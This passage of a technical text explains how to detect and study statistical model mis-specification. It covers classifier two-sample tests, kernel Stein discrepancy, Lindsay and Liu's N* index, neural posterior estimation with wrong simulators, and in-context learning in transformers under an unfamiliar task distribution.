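The analyst can train a classifier to find a statistic instead of choosing one herself. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The analyst mixes equal numbers of real and generated examples, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the remaining m examples. If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy is approximately Gaussian with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4m).

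With m = 1,000, an accuracy above 52.6% rejects the model at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, the power is about 35% with m = 1,000 and about 99% with m = 10,000. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on conference papers from different subject areas. A small neural network separated all five pairs of areas in every trial, with test sets of 138 to 394 papers. When both samples came from the same area, the test gave a false positive in 0.2% of trials.

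The test needs only samples, so a developer can use it on any generative model, including one that cannot compute probabilities. The examples that the classifier labels most confidently also show where the model goes wrong. However, an accuracy of 50% means only that this classifier found no difference. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that a developer can make a model look good by not training a strong enough classifier.

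When the gap is small, even the best classifier does little better than chance. If the KL divergence is D, its accuracy is at most ½ + ½√(D/2), which is 51.1% for D = 0.001. At that accuracy, a power of 95% requires about 21,600 test examples. Longer examples make the task easier. If Chinchilla is 40 nats from the truth over a page, as the earlier scaling law implies, an ideal classifier could classify most pages correctly.

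### The kernel Stein discrepancy

Some models give the density only up to an unknown constant, because calculating the constant requires an intractable sum or integral. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, avoid the constant by using the slope of ln q(x) with respect to the data x, which stays the same when q is multiplied by a constant. This slope, s_q(x), is also called a score, although the score described earlier was a slope with respect to the parameters.

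The method rests on Stein's identity. For smooth densities on the real line, p equals q if and only if

E_p[s_q(x)f(x) + f′(x)] = 0

for every smooth function f that satisfies a condition at the boundaries. If q is the standard Gaussian, s_q(x) = −x. Taking f(x) = 1 then checks that the mean is 0, and f(x) = x gives E_p[1 − x²] = 0, which checks the average square. Other functions check other features. The kernel Stein discrepancy is the square of the largest violation over all functions of limited norm in an RKHS. It has a simple estimate:

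average over all pairs i ≠ j of u(x_i, x_j),

where u combines the scores at the two points with a kernel k and its derivatives:

u(x, x′) = s_q(x)k s_q(x′) + s_q(x)∂k/∂x′ + s_q(x′)∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′.

The analyst finds the rejection threshold by repeatedly recomputing the average with random weights on the data.

With enough data, the test detects any fixed difference that meets its conditions, but some large differences barely affect the statistic. Suppose a model gives the two earlier clusters equal weight, but 90% of the real data fall in one of them. Near each cluster, the slope of the log-density is the same whatever the weights, so the discrepancy is almost zero. But the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, and counting the points in each cluster would reveal the error.

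The basic test checks whether the data came from a single distribution chosen in advance. An analyst who fits the model's parameters to the same data has to correct for this, because fitting makes the model seem to match the data better than it does. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) develops a test of whether the data came from any distribution in a parametric family.

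| Test | What it compares | Example of what it misses | Use on large generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information matrix | Two estimates of Fisher information | Dependence between coin flips | Impractical for all the weights |
| Predictive check | A chosen statistic of real and simulated data | Anything that doesn't affect the statistic | Yes, from samples |
| Classifier | Real and generated examples | Differences the classifier cannot learn | Yes, from samples |
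| Kernel Stein | The model's score and the data | Wrong weights on separate clusters | Possible if the data are continuous and the score is available |

The basic kernel test requires continuous data and text is discrete, so the test does not apply to language models. *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2021) lists extensions to discrete data, networks and latent variable models.

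### How many observations a test needs

An analyst who knows both the model and the true distribution can use the likelihood ratio, the most powerful test. In *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, Shalizi notes that the probability of missing the difference between the two falls exponentially with the sample size n, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.001 nats per observation, the exponential factor e^(−0.001n) falls to 5% at about 3,000 observations.

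This is the usual rule of thumb for a power of 95%, but it leaves out the cost of limiting false alarms. For a small divergence D spread evenly over the observations, the power at a 5% false-alarm rate is about

Φ(√(2nD) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With 3,000 observations the power is about 79%, and reaching 95% takes about 5,400. Either way, the number required is inversely proportional to D.

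Detecting mis-specification takes more observations when the alternative is unknown. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, tested whether samples from a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a Gaussian, were Gaussian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, rejected half of the samples when each contained 485 observations. A test designed to distinguish these two distributions would need only about 100. When Lindsay and Liu compared the logistic samples with Gaussian samples of the same size instead of the exact Gaussian distribution, they needed about 2,650. Tests that compare a generative model's samples with real data need more observations for the same reason, although a developer can reduce the amount of real data needed by generating many more samples.

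### Measuring adequacy by sample size

Joseph Berkson observed in 1938 that a goodness-of-fit test will reject a normal curve fitted to any real measurements if there are about 200,000 of them. An analyst who knows this in advance learns nothing from the rejection, and needs to know how far the data depart from the curve.

Lindsay and Liu proposed measuring how mis-specified a model is by N\*, the sample size at which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject the model half of the time. N\* is infinite for a correct model. For a slightly wrong model, it is inversely proportional to the squared distance on which the test is based. In likelihood-ratio tests of tables of counts, halving the KL divergence therefore roughly doubles N\*.

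In one of their examples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected a Gaussian model for the blood pressures of 1,239 women (p = 0.0016). When they repeated the test on smaller samples drawn from the data, it rejected the model for 13% of samples of 100 and half of samples of 315, so N\* was 315. A Gaussian therefore describes samples of 100 women well, although it is not exactly right.

Two tables of counts show how misleading the usual test result can be. One classifies 592 people by hair and eye colour, and the other classifies 25,263 families by income and number of children. The model for each table assumes that the two characteristics are independent.

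| Table | Observations | Chi-square statistic | N\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and eye colour | 592 | 138 | 32 |
| Children and income | 25,263 | 569 | 425 |

Independence describes the second table much better than the first, since the second table's N\* is 13 times as large. The second table appears to contradict independence more strongly only because it has so many more observations, which make its chi-square statistic larger.

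The index depends on the test. For the blood pressures, it was 220 with the Shapiro–Wilk test and 240 with a chi-square test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive to the centre of the distribution than to the tails, so it could give a high index to a model that fits the tails poorly, even when extreme values matter most. Rounding the data can also change the result. A Gaussian model passed for the heights of 2,603 women recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, but failed when Lindsay and Liu rounded the heights to whole centimetres.

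Estimating N\* from subsamples also requires a dataset much larger than N\*. Lindsay and Liu consider the estimate quite uncertain when the dataset is less than about ten times N\*. The blood-pressure dataset is only four times as large, so 315 would be a rough figure for a wider population. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) adds that the estimate can never exceed the size of the dataset. It proposes instead measuring the share of the data that the analyst would have to treat as contamination for the model to fit the rest.

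### What source data cannot test

The formula for power assumes that the gap is spread evenly, but a small average gap can also come from large errors on rare inputs. If a language model's divergence is 10 nats on one question in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the average is again 0.001 nats, but the developer needs about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of including at least one with the error. If the source never produces such questions, no number of source examples will reveal the error, even though these questions may be common in the target.

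A classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from unlabelled target inputs can show that the inputs have changed. But covariate shift also assumes that the relation between inputs and outputs has stayed the same. Unlabelled data cannot show whether it has, because they would look the same if every label were reversed.

A developer can test for covariate shift with even a few target labels. Suppose a classifier's weighted source errors imply a 10% error rate on the target if covariate shift holds, but the relation between inputs and labels has changed and the true rate is 30%. The developer labels 30 random target cases and rejects the assumption if the classifier gets seven or more wrong. This test has about a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the change. It cannot rule out changes that leave the error rate the same.

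### After a failed test

An analyst can't tell from a rejection alone what to change, but she can look at where the model and the data disagree. For the line fitted to y = x², the errors are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, which suggests adding an x² term. If the fault doesn't affect her purpose, she can keep the model and correct its error bars.

*The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) proposes widening the error bars by doing the inference at a sample size too small to reject the model. For the blood pressures, using 315 observations instead of 1,239 would make an interval for the mean about twice as wide. The paper argues that this is consistent with ordinary practice, since an analyst who had collected only 315 observations would have accepted the model and its interval. This argument does not guarantee the wider interval's coverage, because the test may miss a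 fault that biases the estimate.

Repeatedly revising a model can produce one that passes by luck. Suppose an analyst tries ten revisions, all of them wrong, and each test has a power of 80%. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one revision passes is 89%. The final model's error bars also won't include the uncertainty added by the search. *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Martinez-Taboada, 2024) presents a test that an analyst can check after every observation of one model without raising the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't correct for trying many models.

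An adjustment can also close the gap between a model's entropy and its loss on human text while making the model worse. Cao and colleagues found that lowering a language model's temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, can bring its entropy down to match its loss, but the loss goes up. Because the entropy of human text is fixed, the model's KL divergence from the true distribution must also increase. Instruction tuning had a similar effect, and left the largest models with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues proved that a different adjustment could close the gap without raising the loss, but it is not practical to run.

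An analyst can protect herself by reserving some data for a single final test and by choosing a statistic she did not use to guide the repairs. However, if the reserved data come from the same source as the rest, the test will miss errors on inputs that the source does not cover. For example, suppose she replaces the line for y = x² on [0, 1] with the ten straight pieces described earlier. With a little noise in the outputs, this model would pass most tests on that range and still be badly wrong at x = 2.

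## Testing how a system behaves when its model is wrong

Goodness-of-fit tests can show that a model is wrong, but they don't show how a system that relies on it will behave. The system might make only small errors, make large errors and raise an alarm, or make large errors with full confidence. To find out which, an experimenter can make the model wrong on purpose. She generates data from a known process, withholds something the learner needs, and compares that learner with a second one that has everything it needs.

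### A design with four cells

An experimenter can make one of two learners mis-specified by withholding an input variable, the true functional form or the noise distribution from it. The two learners should otherwise have the same training examples, training procedure and alarm rule. The experimenter then tests both learners on the source distribution and on a shifted target distribution, which gives four combinations to compare.

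The gap between the two learners' errors on the source shows how much error the wrong model adds under ordinary testing, which uses source data. The rise in the well-specified learner's error from source to target comes from having too few informative data for the target. If the mis-specified learner's error rises by more than that, the extra rise comes from mis-specification and shift acting together.

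Withholding a variable from the learner can break the covariate shift assumption. In the earlier drinks example, a heatwave changes the relation between the recorded facts and the purchases, so the assumption holds only for a learner that has the temperature. To test covariate shift alone, the experimenter has to keep the distribution of the hidden variable the same at each value of the visible inputs.

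Because she knows the true process, she can calculate mis-specification error and excess risk separately. She can also measure coverage and how often the system raises an alarm. The silent-failure rate combines accuracy and alarms:

silent-failure rate = share of all cases with an error above a set limit and no alarm.

A system that flags every case has a rate of zero, so the figure means little without the share of cases flagged.

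In a small illustrative test, the true process is y = x² plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two learners receive the same 100 examples from [0, 1] and must predict on [1, 2]. One fits a quadratic and the other fits a straight line. Both compute 95% prediction intervals by the standard formula. An error is large if the predicted average is wrong by more than 0.25, and an alarm sounds when the stated standard error of that average exceeds 0.1. The results are approximate.

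| Measure | Quadratic, source | Quadratic, target | Line, source | Line, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-specification error | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Excess risk | 0.0003 | 0.026 | 0.0003 | 1.34 |
| Coverage | 95% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| Cases flagged | 0% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Large errors | 0% | 11% | 0% | 92% |
| Silent failures | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 92% |

On the source distribution, the line has the intended coverage and makes no large errors. Under distribution shift, even the quadratic makes large errors in 11% of cases, because 100 examples from [0, 1] do not determine its curvature precisely enough. But its standard error grows where its predictions are poor, so it flags nearly all of these cases, while the line flags none of its own. With 10,000 training examples, the quadratic no longer makes large errors, but the line still does.

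The rate of silent failures depends on the alarm as well as the model. A rule that flagged every input outside the training range would eliminate the line's silent failures without improving its predictions.

### Inference with a wrong simulator

Scientists often have a simulator that generates data from chosen parameters but no formula for the likelihood. In simulation-based inference, they draw many parameters from a prior, simulate data from each, and use the pairs to infer which parameters produced the real data. Neural posterior estimation trains a network on these pairs to output a posterior for any dataset.

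A wrong simulator harms this method in two ways. First, even the exact posterior would concentrate on the best-fitting parameter, which *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls a "wrong-yet-interpretable" outcome. Second, the network may fail to approximate that posterior, because it was trained only on simulated data. If the simulator cannot produce anything like the real data, those data are out-of-distribution inputs for the network. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites evidence that even a moderate mismatch affects accuracy and calibration.

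*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) combines two earlier methods. Preconditioning, which Wang and others introduced in 2024 for correct simulators, concentrates training on simulations that resemble the observed data. The robust step, from a 2022 paper by Ward and others, treats some of the observed summary statistics as possibly corrupted. It draws cleaned versions that the simulator could have produced and gives those to the neural network that estimates the posterior.

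The first experiment modelled 200 observations as draws from a Weibull distribution with an unknown shape parameter, but 5% of them came from a Gaussian centred on −1. The network's inputs were the mean, the variance and the minimum. A Weibull distribution allows only positive values, so the simulator could never match the negative minimum. The second experiment used six interacting time series with a constant drift of 0.05 that the simulator lacked. The drift changed the overall mean but not the other seven summaries. Each method had 20,000 simulations per dataset. The table gives averages over 100 datasets for one of two versions of preconditioning.

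| Method | Weibull: bias in shape | Weibull: coverage | Drift: bias in noise level | Drift: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.01 | 0% | 0.40 | 100% |
| Robust step only | 4.60 | 30% | 0.38 | 76% |
| Preconditioning only | 0.33 | 19% | 0.10 | 50% |
| Both | 0.05 | 85% | 0.01 | 98% |

The intended coverage was 95%. The other version of preconditioning, combined with the robust step, reached 98% in the first experiment and 100% in the second.

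The plain network's perfect coverage in the drift experiment is misleading. Its intervals contained the true noise level because they were nearly as wide as the prior, which was uniform between 0 and 1. The true value was 0.1, so the prior's mean of 0.5 was 0.40 too high, and its root-mean-square distance from the truth was 0.49. The network's posterior had the same bias and root-mean-square distance, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about the noise level.

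Coverage must also be measured against a target, and a wrong model may have no true parameter value. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) uses the parameter value that minimises a chosen discrepancy from the true distribution. In the Weibull experiment, Kelly and colleagues similarly used the shape parameter that best matched the mean and variance of the contaminated data. This value may differ from the one that generated the clean 95% of the data, so good coverage here doesn't mean that a method has recovered the uncontaminated process.

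All the comparisons in the table use a wrong simulator, so without matching runs on clean data, we can't tell how much of the plain network's failure comes from the planted error. The Weibull prior also generates extreme simulations, which make training difficult even when the simulator is right.

*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested a two-dimensional Gaussian problem with a correct model and with gradually larger errors in the prior or the likelihood. It used a classifier to compare each network's posterior with the correct one. Two neural methods, each with 100 simulations, got worse as the error grew, and a wrong prior did more damage than a wrong likelihood. Real measurements with known parameters can reduce this damage. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025), a correction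 for wrong priors improved as the number of such measurements rose from 10 to 50 to 200.

Kelly and colleagues also fitted a cell-growth simulator to the volumes of four pancreatic tumours, measured daily for 19 to 32 days. The combined method reproduced three of the growth curves best and tied for best on the fourth. Nobody knows the true growth parameters, so this experiment supports the method's predictions but cannot measure its coverage.

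### A linear map on non-linear mechanisms

A causal abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a simpler one. It is accurate if intervening on the detailed model and then mapping the result gives the same distribution as mapping first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simpler model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) uses distributionally robust optimisation to learn linear maps that minimise the worst-case error over a ball of noise distributions around the observed one.

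One of their tests used a model with the wrong functional form. They trained the maps, which reduce six variables to three, on a simulated model of lung-cancer diagnosis in which every mechanism was linear. They then tested the maps on data whose mechanisms included a sine function, with the same causal graph and noise. The ordinary method, which has a ball of radius zero, had an average error of 338.7. The robust method had an error of 500.1 with the radius derived from their theory and 327.4 with the radius that performed best.

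The improvement is therefore about 3%, and it depends on choosing the radius by its results. A developer who used the theoretical radius would have done almost 50% worse than with no robustness. The derivation of that radius accounts for sampling error in the noise distribution but not for a wrong mechanism. The experiment also has no learner with access to the sine function, so it doesn't show how much of the error a better map could have removed.

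The gains were much larger on images of coloured digits rotated by 30 degrees. The relative error was 28% with the best radius, 102% with the theoretical one, and 277% for the best competing method. However, the test corrected each prediction's average using the true values from the test data, which a deployed system would not have.

### Transformers prompted with unfamiliar functions

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. An experimenter can control which tasks a transformer is trained on by generating the training prompts from a known class of functions. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) explain that an ideal transformer trained this way would predict like a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of training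 tasks. The experimenter can then make that prior mis-specified by testing the transformer on functions that the prior excludes, even if the network could represent them.

With a correct prior, real transformers come close to this ideal. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained one on a mixture of linear functions and one type of non-linear function. On new functions from the same mixture, its predictions were essentially the same as the exact Bayesian ones after three or four examples. Aswadi and colleagues trained another transformer on coin flips and gave it 32 flips with five ones. They had it continue the sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each result. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior for the coin's bias.

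Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested how transformers behave when their prior is wrong. They trained transformers on noiseless polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on a wider range of coefficients while leaving the inputs unchanged. Least squares with the right degree recovers every such polynomial exactly. The table gives mean squared errors for straight lines. Its third column gives the calculated error of the best-fitting line whose coefficients stay within the training range. A Bayesian who used the training prior and allowed for a tiny amount of noise would end up with this line.

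| Largest test coefficient | Transformer | Best line within training range | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 32.4 | 0 |

Naim and colleagues conclude that the transformer has not learned least squares, and the table supports this conclusion. They attribute the collapse to the architecture, because the last step before the output rescales the network's internal vector to a limited length, so the predictions cannot exceed a fixed bound. When they trained a network without this step, it did very well on familiar functions, but its error still grew sharply on larger coefficients. They also found that under shift, the network can base its prediction on only a few of the examples.

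The third column shows that the transformer did somewhat better than the best line within the training range in every test with a wider range of coefficients than in training, so a wrong prior alone could be a simpler explanation for errors this large. The architecture may still explain why other training methods did not help, since a wider training range and several other changes altered the error levels but did not remove the collapse.

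Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the four-cell design in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained two copies of a small GPT-2 network on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One copy was also trained on multiples of sin 3x, and the other on combinations of sin x and sin 2x. Both copies had the same total amount of training. The table gives the squared error after 30 to 39 examples in the prompt.

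| Fifth type of training function | The four basic functions | Combinations of all four |
|---|---|---|
| sin 3x | 0.00002 | 0.18 |
| sin x with sin 2x | 0.00004 | 0.0007 |

Neither copy was trained on combinations of all four functions. The first copy's error on these combinations was 0.22 after a few examples and still 0.18 after more than 30, compared with 0.36 for random guessing. Ordinary regression on the four functions would need only four noiseless examples to find the correct combination. Since both copies have the same architecture, the first copy's failure comes from its training tasks, not from an inability to represent the answer.

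Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a large pre-trained language model, to fit functions. The contrast was weaker on a practical task, calling software tools. They trained one version of LLaMA-2 only on requests that need a single tool, and another on both those and requests that need several. On new requests for several tools, with 16 examples in the prompt, the first version was 26.3% accurate and the second 32.0%. The examples had raised accuracy by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points respectively, so even the first version learned something from them.

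A wider range of training tasks can make the prior less restrictive. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions. Above a certain diversity of tasks, the networks switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all linear functions. Aswadi and colleagues describe a similar switch as the number of training tasks grows. That switch departs from the Bayesian ideal, because the best predictor for a finite list of training tasks would use only the tasks on that list.

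Prior-data fitted networks, which some deployed tools use, learn from simulated datasets and then make predictions for a real table of data in a single pass. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide these networks' error into three parts. Prior error comes from unrealistic simulations, context error from too few rows in the table, and amortisation error from the network's imperfect imitation of Bayesian prediction. They found that amortisation error was generally small but persisted, even in larger networks, in situations that were rare in the simulations.

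*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp et al., 2026) describes one way prior error can arise. In common priors for these networks, the distribution of inputs carries information about how inputs determine labels. If the true distribution lies outside the prior, the network may give more weight to an explanation that fits the inputs better but the labels worse.

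### Tests of deployed systems

The developer of a deployed system doesn't know the true distribution and has no learner with the right model to compare it with. She can still remove information or change the data in a controlled way.

A developer can test a system by removing context, which means hiding information the system normally receives. Suppose 20% of patients take a drug that raises their risk of a complication from 5% to 40%. If the developer deletes the list of medicines from every record, the correct prediction for a patient becomes 12% when nothing else is known about them. A system that still predicts 5% for everyone is treating a missing list as an empty one. The test shows whether the system's stated confidence responds to lost information, but it cannot reveal the effect of a variable that nobody recorded.

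Holding out a whole domain, such as one hospital or one type of camera, tests the system on a real shift that the developer did not design. The number of domains limits what she can conclude, however many cases each one contains. Suppose a system works in five hospitals that it did not train on. Even if they are a random sample of all hospitals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share where it would fail is 45%. To lower this limit to 5%, she would need to test 59 hospitals and find no failures.

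In a time split, the developer trains on data up to a certain date and tests on later data. This resembles actual use and includes changes that nobody thought to simulate. But the inputs and their relation to the outputs may have changed together, and one later year is only one example of how the world can change. If the system includes a language model whose training text comes partly from the test period, the test will be too easy.

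Stress tests use cases chosen to provoke a particular failure, such as corrupted images, rare groups of people or misleading prompts. They can prove that a weakness exists and show whether the system raises an alarm, but they can't show how often the failure will occur in use, because the tester chose the cases. Passing a stress test is evidence only about the changes it included. *ODP-Bench* found that results on synthetic corruptions can be much more favourable than results on other shifts.

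To estimate the silent-failure rate in use, the developer has to label some cases that raised no alarm. If she labels 300 random unflagged cases and finds no large errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate of large errors in unflagged cases is about 1%. A system that handles a million unflagged cases a year could still have up to 10,000 silent failures. The estimate applies only to the period and places the sample came from.

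### Telling mis-specification from thin data

When a deployed system fails after a real shift, the developer usually can't tell whether its model family is wrong or it had too little relevant data. The inputs that become common after a shift are typically those that were rare before it, so both problems cause errors on the same inputs. For example, a classifier trained on 50,000 scans of adults and 200 of children may do badly on children for either reason. If the system isn't given the patient's age, a third possible explanation is that the same signs mean something different in children.

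Collecting more data can help separate the first two explanations. Suppose that with 200 scans of children, the error rate is 16 percentage points above the best achievable, and that the part of this excess caused by thin data halves each time the number of scans doubles. If thin data cause all of the excess, it will be about 8 points with 400 scans and 4 with 800. If the model family causes 12 of the 16 points, the excess will be about 14 points with 400 scans and 13 with 800. In practice, the best achievable rate is unknown, and the scans the developer needs are hard to get.

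New data also change which member of a mis-specified family fits best, so the error on the target can fall even though the family is still wrong. In the design with y = x², suppose the experimenter adds examples from [1, 2] until they make up half of the training set. The line's squared error falls from 1.34 to 0.09 on [1, 2] but rises from 0.006 to 0.09 on [0, 1], while the quadratic's error does not rise on either range. Someone who measured only the error on [1, 2] could wrongly conclude that the problem was a lack of data. A developer should therefore check whether new data from one domain make the system worse on another, although in a neural network this can also happen because further training has overwritten what it learned before.

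She can also train several copies with different random seeds. If they disagree on the target, as the copies of the retinal classifier did on a new type of camera, the training data are probably consistent with several rules. Even if they agree, the data may be insufficient, because copies with the same architecture and training method may all fill a gap in the data with the same wrong rule.
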